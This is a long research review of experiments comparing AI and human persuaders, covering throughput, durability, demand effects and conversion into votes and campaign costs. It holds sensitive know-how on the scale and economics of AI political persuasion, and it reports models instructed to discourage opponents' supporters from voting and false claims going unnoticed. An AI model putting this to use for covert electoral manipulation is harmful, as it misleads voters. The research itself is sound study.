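AI was more persuasive than every human group. Adding AI's lead to each group's effect gives about 12.9 pp every time, so the leads appear to be based on a single AI average across the three experiments. The debaters trailed by 6.0 pp when compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment.

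Skill and incentives helped the humans. Tournament winners were 2.5 pp more persuasive than random lay people, and the debaters gained another 1.1 pp. But the canvassers, despite years of professional practice, were no more persuasive than the tournament winners.

### Was any individual as good as AI?

The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, since a group average doesn't show whether a few people were exceptionally persuasive. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 pp, for one of the debaters, below AI's average of 13.9 pp.

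This evidence is limited because each debater held only about 20 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability precisely. The researchers therefore used a method that pulls individual estimates towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly more persuasive than AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. The results make it unlikely that many persuaders of this kind can match AI, but they are weak evidence about exceptional individuals. Linch, for instance, compares AI with Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, an ability no experiment has tested.

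AI led on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 pp. Its advantage was greatest with people who disagreed at the start. Among participants at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, it led by 8.7 pp, compared with 3.7 pp at the 75th. It also did somewhat better with people who knew less about the issue.

### Eight hours of coaching

Chess and Go players have learned from programs that beat them, and perhaps debaters could too. The researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also ask what the AI would have written instead at any point in those conversations. Until then, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were.

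Coaching made the debaters' messages 19 per cent longer and led them to make 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, and the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero. Coached debaters still had the largest human effect in the study, 9.7 pp, but AI's effect was 4.1 pp larger.

The small gain is about what one would expect from the change in their writing. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 pp per additional claim, 1.6 more claims would add only 0.5 pp. The debaters learned what the AI was doing but could not do it on nearly the same scale. They had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second.

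### An AI that types like a debater

The researchers next tested whether AI's lead depended on its advantage in throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. They made some AI models write about 51 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before each reply, matching the debaters' averages.

The delay was easy to impose, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length each day, using the formula

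requested length = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

where *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and *M* is the model's average length so far. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words halfway through. The formula then asks for (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, so that its final average will be 51.

With these limits, AI's lead disappeared. Restricted AI and coached debaters differed by 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6), while unrestricted AI was 4.2 pp more persuasive than restricted AI (2.8 to 5.5). The coached debaters had slightly more room than the restricted AI, with messages averaging about 61 words.

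Participants were randomly assigned to the restricted AI, so this is strong evidence that writing more and faster makes an AI more persuasive. It is also evidence against the idea that the models had found psychological techniques that no human knows, since such techniques should have preserved at least some of the advantage in fifty-word messages. The experiment with GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 fits this explanation. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did, and without personal facts about them it was not clearly more persuasive than they were.

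### Are the extra claims responsible?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that throughput matters because it lets AI fit more factual claims into a conversation. The restriction cut the number of claims by about two-thirds. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 11.8 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

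The researchers found that persuasion was closely related to the logarithm of the number of claims across 13 groups of persuaders (R² = 0.89). The relation was equally close among the four human groups alone, but four unrelated points would fit a straight line that well about 6 per cent of the time. The groups also differed in training, motivation and writing ability, any of which could affect both how many claims they made and how persuasive they were.

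A comparison of the restricted AI with the coached debaters raises a further difficulty:

| Persuader | Words per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | about 61 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Restricted AI | about 51 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | about 37 | 13.9 |

(The debaters' claims are calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent.)

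The restricted AI made 12 claims to the coached debaters' 4.6 but was no more persuasive. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is about 38 per cent of the gap between the uncoached debaters' 3 claims and the unrestricted AI's 37. If the number of claims alone explained the 5.6 pp difference in persuasion between those last two groups, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 2 pp, which is just outside the measured interval. Perhaps the coached debaters explained their facts better or chose more relevant ones.

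The researchers' own analysis weakly supports this. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found that humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI (−0.1 to 3.0). When they left out the restricted AI, AI was 0.9 pp more persuasive than humans (−1.1 to 3.0). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the number of claims could account for most of AI's lead, though other factors may also matter.

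The restriction also changed length and speed together. Testing one version with long, slow replies and another with short, instant ones would have shown which mattered. Shorter messages contain fewer explanations and examples as well as fewer claims, and a wait of a minute and a half may make people less attentive.

Slow, brief replies also made the AI seem more human, raising its human-likeness rating by 7.5 points, and this could itself have made it less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with every participant, but the researchers told some of them that they were talking with a person. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. An AI that answers with 294 words in under a second is easy to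 recognise, so some of its lead might come from people's reluctance to argue with machines. The restriction would have weakened that reluctance too. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought their partner was, because the question could have affected later conversations.

Confident wording is another possible cause. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than the human persuaders did, and that such wording was associated with greater compliance. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, but word count did not reliably predict compliance after the researchers controlled for the other features. These analyses were exploratory, and a long list of facts is less useful for a quiz question with a correct answer than for a debate about policy.

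### Raising money for Save the Children

The institute's earlier study of petitions had found that the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the best at getting people to act, so AI's lead on policy opinions might have disappeared when the aim was a donation. In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers recruited from the fundraising firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The cause favoured the humans, because the firm had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in the petition study. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

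In the version of the article revised in November 2026, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. In the June version, the effects were 17.2 and 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1). In both versions, AI's effect was roughly three times that of the canvassers.

In the June analysis, AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did. Among those who gave, the average donation was 12.9 pence larger after a conversation with AI. The difference in donation size is harder to interpret, because the people AI persuaded to donate may have differed from those the canvassers persuaded.

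Participants also rated AI higher on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, such as arousing emotion or helping people plan their donation. Claude's instructions covered only one of the seven. It may have used the others unprompted, or people who had just enjoyed a conversation and given money may have rated everything about it more favourably.

Linch objected that the claim of nearly threefold effectiveness overstates the result, since gifts of a fraction of a pound may not resemble ordinary donations. The objection is reasonable, because AppcoUK's donors had given about £36 each of their own money, whereas the participants were dividing a bonus they had just received. The experiment shows that AI can beat professionals at persuading people to give small sums in a chat, which goes further than changing a rating, but a regular monthly donation is a much bigger decision.

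### Was the contest fair to the humans?

The human persuaders had prepared and could win prizes, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain AI's lead. They showed no sign of tiring, although they often held several conversations in a row. In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI, but AI's lead remained when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

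However, the platform disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so debaters who had spent eight hours on research could not paste in prepared arguments. They also could not type while waiting for the other person's reply. These rules probably matter because AI's lead depended on throughput. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of good paragraphs could send 300 words almost as quickly as an AI.

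Speech would remove much of the same handicap. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute and took 95 seconds over each reply. Speaking at an ordinary rate of around 150 words a minute, they could have said about 240 words in that time. AI would still have more facts to draw on, but it would lose most of its advantage in volume because listeners can only take in speech so fast. Hackenburg and colleagues note that voice, a face and a persuader's standing may also help humans in a courtroom or a negotiation. They cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and good listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. That research did not test whether debaters who could speak would still lose to AI.

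The participants were also talking with strangers. People often hear political arguments from friends, colleagues or a local representative they already trust, and the researchers acknowledge that AI's advantage may not extend to such persuaders. Their conclusions became more cautious over time. Hackenburg (2026) first presented the results in March, in *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, as part of a "science of superhuman persuasion". The November revision limits its conclusion to text conversations and the experts who took part. The evidence is strong for text chat between strangers, a form that much online campaigning and fundraising could take.

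### Who would gain from it?

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two opposite consequences. One is that influence becomes more concentrated. Large companies, campaigns and governments can most easily pay for the best models and reach people with them. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

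The other is that good advocacy becomes cheap. A small charity, a group of local activists or someone in court without a lawyer could use an AI that persuades better than the champion debaters in this study. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who gives a further reason for optimism. He argues that if AI persuades by supplying facts, then people are responding to evidence, and what they can be persuaded of remains tied to reality. He adds that people can refuse to engage.

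Stafford's argument depends on the facts being true, but listeners in this study rarely noticed false claims, so persuasion depends less on truth than he suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI's accuracy should be judged against that of whatever persuasion it replaces.

Whether AI can help small organisations persuade people depends partly on the total cost. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a useful saving, but persuading thousands of voters would still be expensive. A lawyer's client or a charity that already has its audience's attention would gain more, because it needs only the argument.

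The experiments cannot show which consequence is more likely, partly because, as in 2025, no participant heard both sides. Equal access would protect against concentrated influence if the effects of two AIs arguing opposite cases to the same people largely cancelled out, but cheap access for everyone else would help much less if the side with the slightly better model or the larger budget still won.

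## How long the effects last: follow-ups from one month to ten

The institute's researchers measured most of these effects within minutes of the conversation, but a campaign that talks to people in spring about an autumn vote needs the change to last for months. The researchers therefore asked some participants for their opinions again, after one month in the first conversation study and after five to ten months in the contest with expert persuaders. Most of AI's effect on opinion had faded by then, but a small part was still detectable.

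### How to measure what remains

Durability is the share of the immediate effect that is still present later. To measure it, researchers ask the treatment and control groups the original questions again, then divide the difference between the groups' averages by the immediate effect. The control group is still essential because news can change everyone's opinion on an issue such as the state pension age over ten months.

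Some participants don't return for the follow-up, and those who do may have been easier to persuade. If so, dividing their later effect by the immediate effect among all participants would overstate how much of the effect lasts. Both of the institute's follow-ups avoid this by calculating both effects using only the participants who returned.

The results could still be biased if people's later opinions affect whether they answer the follow-up. Suppose a conversation moves 100 people by 10 points each, and a few months later 50 of them have kept the whole change and 50 have lost it, so the true durability is 50 per cent. If all 50 who kept the change answer the follow-up but only 25 of the others do, the average remaining change among those who answer is 10 × 50 ÷ 75, or about 6.7 points. Their immediate change was 10 points, so the measured durability is 67 per cent.

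### After one month

The one-month follow-up covered both Study 1 conversations with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, and the 200-word message it had written. Hackenburg and colleagues reported these effects among people who returned, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the later ones:

| Treatment | Immediate effect (pp) | One month later (pp) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
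| GPT-4o, second conversation | 8.99 | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| Written message | 6.05 | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |

The effects of the two conversations did not clearly differ in durability. Dividing the intervals by the immediate effects gives roughly 24 to 48 per cent for the first and 32 to 51 per cent for the second.

Conversation was initially 2.94 pp more persuasive than the written message, but a month later its lead was only about 0.1 pp, a statistically significant decline of 2.84 pp (0.47 to 5.21). The best estimate is that a nine-minute conversation and a short text had about the same effect after a month. Conversation could still have had an advantage of nearly 2 pp, because few people read the message and the later estimates are imprecise. The 2025 claim that conversation is clearly more persuasive was about its immediate impact, and these figures provide little evidence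 that it holds a month later.

### After five to ten months

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone whom AI or a human had tried to persuade in the expert contest, along with the control participants, to answer again. The median delay was 10 months for the experiments with lay people and debaters, and 5 months for the canvassers' experiment on policy opinions. In these experiments, 2,782 people rated every policy they had discussed once more, about 69 per cent of the original 4,055. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives these results:

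| Persuader | Immediate effect (pp) | At follow-up (pp) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

AI's effect was still statistically significant and the human persuaders' effect was not, but this does not mean that AI's effect fades more slowly. Dividing the later intervals by the immediate effects gives a range of about 3 to 26 per cent of the effect remaining for AI, and 0 to 26 per cent for humans. The researchers had thought AI's effect might fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to be less stable. They found no sign of this, but the intervals were so wide that they could have missed a moderate difference.

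Return rates did not differ between people who had talked with AI and people who had talked with humans. AI's lead also held when the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and when they made pessimistic assumptions about those who did not return. Many participants had several conversations, about four each on average, often with different kinds of persuader. When they did not return, their absence removed answers from several groups, which makes a large bias less likely. As a rough check on AI's own effect, if none of it remained among the 31 per cent who did not return, the average across everyone would be 1.9 × 0.69, or about 1.3 pp.

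The follow-up was not pre-registered, but the researchers reused their pre-registered statistical models and replaced only the immediate answers with the later ones, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable method. The lower limit of 0.4 pp is close to zero, so the evidence that any effect survived is much weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect.

The effect on donations did not measurably last. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. People who had talked with AI gave an estimated 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with canvassers (2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more), compared with 14.7 pence more the first time. Donating again is a harder test than rating an opinion again,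 because someone can still believe a charity does good work but feel that one gift was enough.

The human persuaders included professional canvassers, and on average their effect had almost disappeared by the follow-up. However, they were typing to strangers about policies that the debaters had chosen. Earlier field experiments, which the researchers cite, found that canvassers can change attitudes durably through long conversations in person. The follow-up therefore suggests that AI's effect lasts at least as well as that of a person using the same text chat, but it does not compare AI with the most durable human methods.

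### Decay that slows down

The two follow-ups together suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost the same proportion of the remaining effect every month, the share left after *n* months would be

share remaining = *r*ⁿ

where *r* is the share left after one month. The one-month results put *r* at 0.36 or 0.42, which gives:

| | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months |
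|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with *r* = 0.36 | 36% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| Prediction with *r* = 0.42 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

Even at the higher rate, an initial effect of 12.9 pp would shrink to about 0.002 pp after ten months, but the measured effect was 1.9 pp. The shorter delay in the canvassers' experiment cannot explain the gap, because the same rate would leave only 0.17 pp after five months, still below the measured interval.

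The effect shrank by about 60 per cent in the first month. To fall from the 36 or 42 per cent that remained then to 14 per cent after ten months, it would have to lose only 10 to 12 per cent of what remained in each later month. If the true effect at ten months was at the bottom of its interval, the later loss would be about 25 per cent a month, still much less than in the first month.

This pattern could arise if a conversation produces both a brief change and a lasting one. For example, if 8 points of a 13-point effect halved every week and the other 5 shrank by 10 per cent a month, about 5.0 points would remain after one month (38 per cent) and 1.7 after ten (13 per cent). The brief part might come from arguments still fresh in people's minds, and the lasting part from the few facts they remember or a conclusion they have adopted. The numbers in this example are invented to fit the results,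 so they illustrate the explanation but do not support it.

The calculation also combines two studies that differed in their policies, participants and conversation lengths. The one-month figures come from GPT-4o, which used eight different strategies, while the later ones come mostly from newer models that all relied on information. If the newer models' effects were more durable from the start, decay need not slow as sharply as the calculation suggests. A constant loss of about 18 per cent a month would also leave 14 per cent after ten months, but 82 per cent would then remain after the first month, about twice the share that remained with GPT-4o. To measure the decay properly, researchers would have to ask the same participants again after a week, a month and several months. They would also need separate follow-ups for repeated conversations and for opinions of candidates, which may fade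 at a different rate.

### Conspiracy beliefs that stayed changed

An earlier American experiment found almost no decay. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory in a three-round conversation that averaged 8.4 minutes. The control group talked with the model about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

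In the first study, with 774 believers, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did (13.8 to 19.7). The researchers asked participants again after 10 days and two months and found no significant change either time. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points (−2.24 to 2.31), so participants probably lost little, if any, of the effect.

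Costello and colleagues also tested whether missing participants could explain this. When they assumed that the 14 per cent who did not return had gone back to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), about three-quarters of the immediate effect. This is a much larger share than remained after one month in the British study.

Costello and colleagues suggested that the change lasted because participants had thought seriously about the evidence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the British conversations were also long and full of facts, yet their effects faded quickly. The subject may matter more. A conspiracy theory makes a factual claim, so someone who learns that a key piece of evidence was false has a lasting reason to doubt it. Support for a policy also depends on values and priorities, which a new fact may not change, and people keep hearing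 arguments from both sides.

The model in the conspiracy experiment also responded to each person's own evidence. In some of the British conversations, the model had the participant's reasons, but it usually argued for a new position rather than against an existing one. None of the experiments varied only the subject or only the type of argument, so the cause of the difference remains unknown.

AI's effects on political opinion may also last longer in some settings. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) reported that conversations with AI reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points in an American sample, and that the effects persisted for one month. They may still have shrunk in that time. Hackenburg and colleagues also called their effects durable, although about 60 per cent had gone after a month.

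### Does persistence rule out politeness?

The researchers who ran the expert contest argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please can't easily explain effects that last for months. To answer out of politeness at the follow-up, participants would have to remember which side their partner had taken on each of several policies, and still want to match it five to ten months later. Some might do this after one month, but it is much less plausible after ten. Participants might also repeat their own last ratings to seem consistent, but few are likely to remember three ratings on a 100-point scale for that long.

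This is a good argument that the surviving 1.9 pp reflects real changes of opinion, but it does not apply to the 11 pp that disappeared. The follow-up alone cannot show how much of that was initial politeness and how much was real opinion change that later faded. Suppose that 9 pp of the immediate effect was genuine and 3.9 pp was politeness. If the politeness vanished and most of the genuine change faded, the researchers would still have measured 12.9 pp at first and 1.9 pp at follow-up. The genuine effect would have been smaller than it seemed but more durable, with 21 per cent remaining instead of 14.

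Direct tests of demand effects offer better evidence about the immediate effect. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a randomly chosen group of them what the researchers hoped to find, which did not change the treatment effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a similar test on 2,254 people from Prolific, where the institute also recruits. One of the three experiments was designed to change attitudes towards a group, which is fairly close to political persuasion.

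In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth changed what participants in 11 standard tasks believed the researchers wanted. They used the responses to calculate limits on the likely bias, which averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If political opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 3 pp, which would account for about a quarter of AI's immediate effect in the expert contest. However, the tasks were not conversations with a persuasive AI, where the bias could be larger or smaller. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a 2026 review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, also concludes that the potential impact is limited.

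Researchers could address the remaining doubt by asking the same policy questions a day or two later in a survey that appears unrelated to the experiment, so that participants have no reason to connect their answers with the AI conversation. Most of a genuine effect should still be present, while an effect based on politeness should largely disappear.

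## From a shift in a survey to a shift in an election

Even if all the persuasion measured in the experiments reflects genuine changes of opinion, those changes won't necessarily affect votes. The institute's researchers paid their participants, but a campaign has to find its own audience and get people to start a conversation. The effect must then last until polling day, change how people vote, and outweigh whatever the other side achieves.

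### Five factors multiplied together

Each step keeps only part of what the step before it delivered, so the steps multiply:

net votes = *N* × *e* × (*d* × *s* × *v* ÷ 100) − *o*

*N* is the number of people a campaign reaches, and *e* is the share of them who engage. The effect on those who engage is *d*, measured in points on the 0–100 scale, and *s* is the share of that effect that lasts until polling day. The conversion rate, *v*, is the number of extra votes per hundred people for each point of opinion change that lasts. The other side wins *o* votes in the same way.

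All the values below are invented. The example values give 1,000,000 × 0.01 × (10 × 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 150 votes. The last column shows how that number changes if only one factor varies.

| Factor | Example | Low to high | Votes, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached, *N* | 1,000,000 | 100,000 to 10,000,000 | 15 to 1,500 |
| Share who engage, *e* | 1% | 0.2% to 20% | 30 to 3,000 |
| Effect on them, *d* | 10 points | 5 to 15 points | 75 to 225 |
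| Share surviving, *s* | 30% | 15% to 50% | 75 to 250 |
| Votes per point, *v* | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 30 to 300 |

If the opponent's effort is worth 100 votes, the campaign has contacted a million people for a net gain of 50.

Doubling any factor doubles the votes, so the factors that can vary most matter most. The ranges for the size of the effect and how much of it lasts are narrow because they roughly follow the experiments. Reach and engagement vary far more between campaigns. In this example, making the model 50% more persuasive would win 75 more votes, while getting 10% of the audience to talk to it instead of 1% would win 1,350 more.

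The calculation also assumes that the factors are unrelated. If the people who agree to talk are mostly existing supporters, or if the easiest people to persuade are the least likely to reply, multiplying the averages gives too high an estimate.

### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller described a version of this problem in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. For a message to change someone's mind, the person must first receive it, by encountering it and taking it in, and then accept it:

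chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received

Zaller argued that these two chances often move in opposite directions. People who follow politics closely receive many messages but readily reject those that conflict with their views. People who ignore politics might accept more, but they receive little. In an invented example:

| Attention to politics | Receive | Accept once received | Change their minds |
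|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

In a survey experiment, nearly everyone receives the message, so researchers measure only whether people accept it. In this example, they would find the least attentive people the easiest to persuade, although a real campaign would change the fewest minds among them.

Lin and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern with AI. In the replies to referees published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they reported that people more involved in politics were consistently less persuaded. The people most open to a chatbot's arguments may therefore be among the hardest to interest in a political conversation.

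### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Research on campaign advertisements and canvassing provides a baseline for AI. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on advertisements with about 34,000 people. The average effects were small overall and similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents, so large effects in opposite directions were not cancelling each other out across these groups.

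Those participants watched the advertisements in a survey. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted voters as they normally would, and concluded that the best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites that review for the slightly more generous estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

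Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed a large archive of experiments that campaigns had run on their own advertisements. In the 2020 races below presidential level, an advertisement moved vote choice in a survey by 1.51 percentage points on average, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the figure of 1.53 in the article's appendix. The researchers estimated that the effect in the field was about a hundredth as large, 0.015 points.

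Applying the same discount to a conversation with AI would reduce a 10-point effect to 0.1 points. That discount is probably too large, because someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is paying attention, whereas many people barely watch advertisements. With a chatbot, most of the loss comes earlier, when people decide not to start a conversation.

### The cost of one persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran two survey experiments to find out how many people accept an AI's arguments, then tried to recruit people in the real world to see how many would receive them.

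In the first experiment, in December 2024, about 5,200 Americans either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay lower college tuition, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy, or watched an unrelated video. The conversation moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.349, not a significant difference. Five weeks later the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. It made no difference whether the AI said it was a human or an AI.

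The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered the tuition policy, transgender people's use of public toilets, and the minimum wage. The advertisements persuaded as many people as the AI did and moved average opinion slightly further, by an extra 0.059 points on the five-point scale. These models are now old, and newer ones outperformed a campaign video in Chen, Kalla and Le's 2026 study.

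For the real-world part, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. When they offered $1 for taking part, they got 102. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. For each method they assumed that a conversation raises support for a policy by 5 percentage points, roughly what had remained after five weeks in the first experiment:

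| Method | Cost of one conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 for chatting | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The comparison depends heavily on the 0.05 in the last row. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's survey effect would remain if it ran as an advertisement on YouTube. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. The researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent, but did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, the video's effect would be 0.7 pp and its cost per persuaded voter would be

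$0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7

which is far cheaper than any of the chatbot methods. The price of the advertisement matters too. The researchers used $50 per thousand viewings, a figure from campaign professionals, but Google's own data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, even the 1 per cent assumption gives a cost of only about $5 to $16.

The choice of 1 per cent is still defensible because it matches the hundredfold discount that Hewitt and colleagues had estimated. Leaving the chatbot's effect undiscounted is harder to justify, because Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through Prolific engaged with the chatbot more willingly than people recruited through Meta. The estimates therefore do not establish that AI is cheaper. A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is also someone who has come to support a policy, and many such people would still vote as before.

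The number of people available also limits how many voters a chatbot can persuade. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would lead to about 57,000 persuaded voters. The researchers estimated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

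These figures imply almost the same yield for each person who sees an advertisement, 0.044 per cent with the chatbot and 0.05 per cent with the video. The calculation for the video assumes that 99 per cent of its effect disappears, while the chatbot's yield is low because 99 per cent of the people who see its advertisement do not go on to use it.

### Reach and persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, a lead author on the institute's main study, made a more general version of this argument in December 2025. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, he argued that researchers focus too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it. Both are equally important in principle, because a message's total impact is its persuasiveness multiplied by its exposure. But widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical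 content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average.

Hewitt and colleagues' results support the second half of this claim. In the 2020 races below presidential level, the true effects of advertisements averaged 1.51 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An advertisement two standard deviations above average would move vote choice by about 2.5 points, or 1.7 times as much as an average one. An average advertisement could match its total effect by reaching 70 per cent more people.

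Reach remains a limit even with AI, because the price of the model was never the main obstacle. At Chen and colleagues' price of about 5 cents a conversation, a model could hold a million conversations for $50,000. But in the unpaid Meta campaign, each conversation cost $3.68, and all but 5 cents of that paid for attention. A free model would have reduced the cost per persuaded voter only from $74 to $73.

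Campaigns could avoid advertising costs by using automated outreach to message people directly, but people might come to resent it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being approached by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Participants were randomly assigned descriptions in which they would talk with either a human or an AI, and the aim was either to inform or to persuade.

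People were equally willing to take part whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. But they rated AI outreach as less acceptable, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also expressed a stronger intention to avoid future campaign contact (by 0.38 and 0.50 points) and a worse opinion of the organisation responsible (by 0.55 and 0.48). If people acted on those intentions, a campaign that sent millions of automated messages would reach more people at first, but fewer would be willing to engage later.

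British participants who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of talking with an AI, so chatbots might help campaigns reach some people who would not open the door to a canvasser. However, participants were responding to an imagined conversation. Average willingness to talk with an AI was near the middle of the scale in both countries, yet fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the real Meta advertisement held even a short conversation.

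Tappin's argument suggests that whoever already has an audience would have the greatest advantage. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate that six major chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A company that made its own chatbot favour one side would not have to pay to reach its users.

### Three national elections

Lin and colleagues asked people about candidates and votes, which are closer to an election result than opinions on policies are. Between 22 August and 5 September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned each person a model that supported one of the two candidates and a topic to discuss with it, either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to that person.

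The conversation lasted three rounds, and participants knew they were talking with an AI. The model's instructions were to promote its candidate, encourage that candidate's supporters to vote, and discourage the opponent's supporters from voting.

In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model had a 3.9-point effect on likely Trump voters. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that this was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Waldron puts the pro-Trump model's effect on likely Harris voters at 1.51 points, but one of the researchers told Science in Poland that it was 2.3.

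Stated votes changed by similar amounts. After people talked with the pro-Harris model, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points (1.21 to 3.05). The pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.41 points (0.57 to 2.26). This suggests that a change in candidate preference converts into stated votes at a fairly high rate, at least when people answer both questions in the same survey. The rate must be much lower for opinions on policies such as court backlogs, which decide few people's votes.

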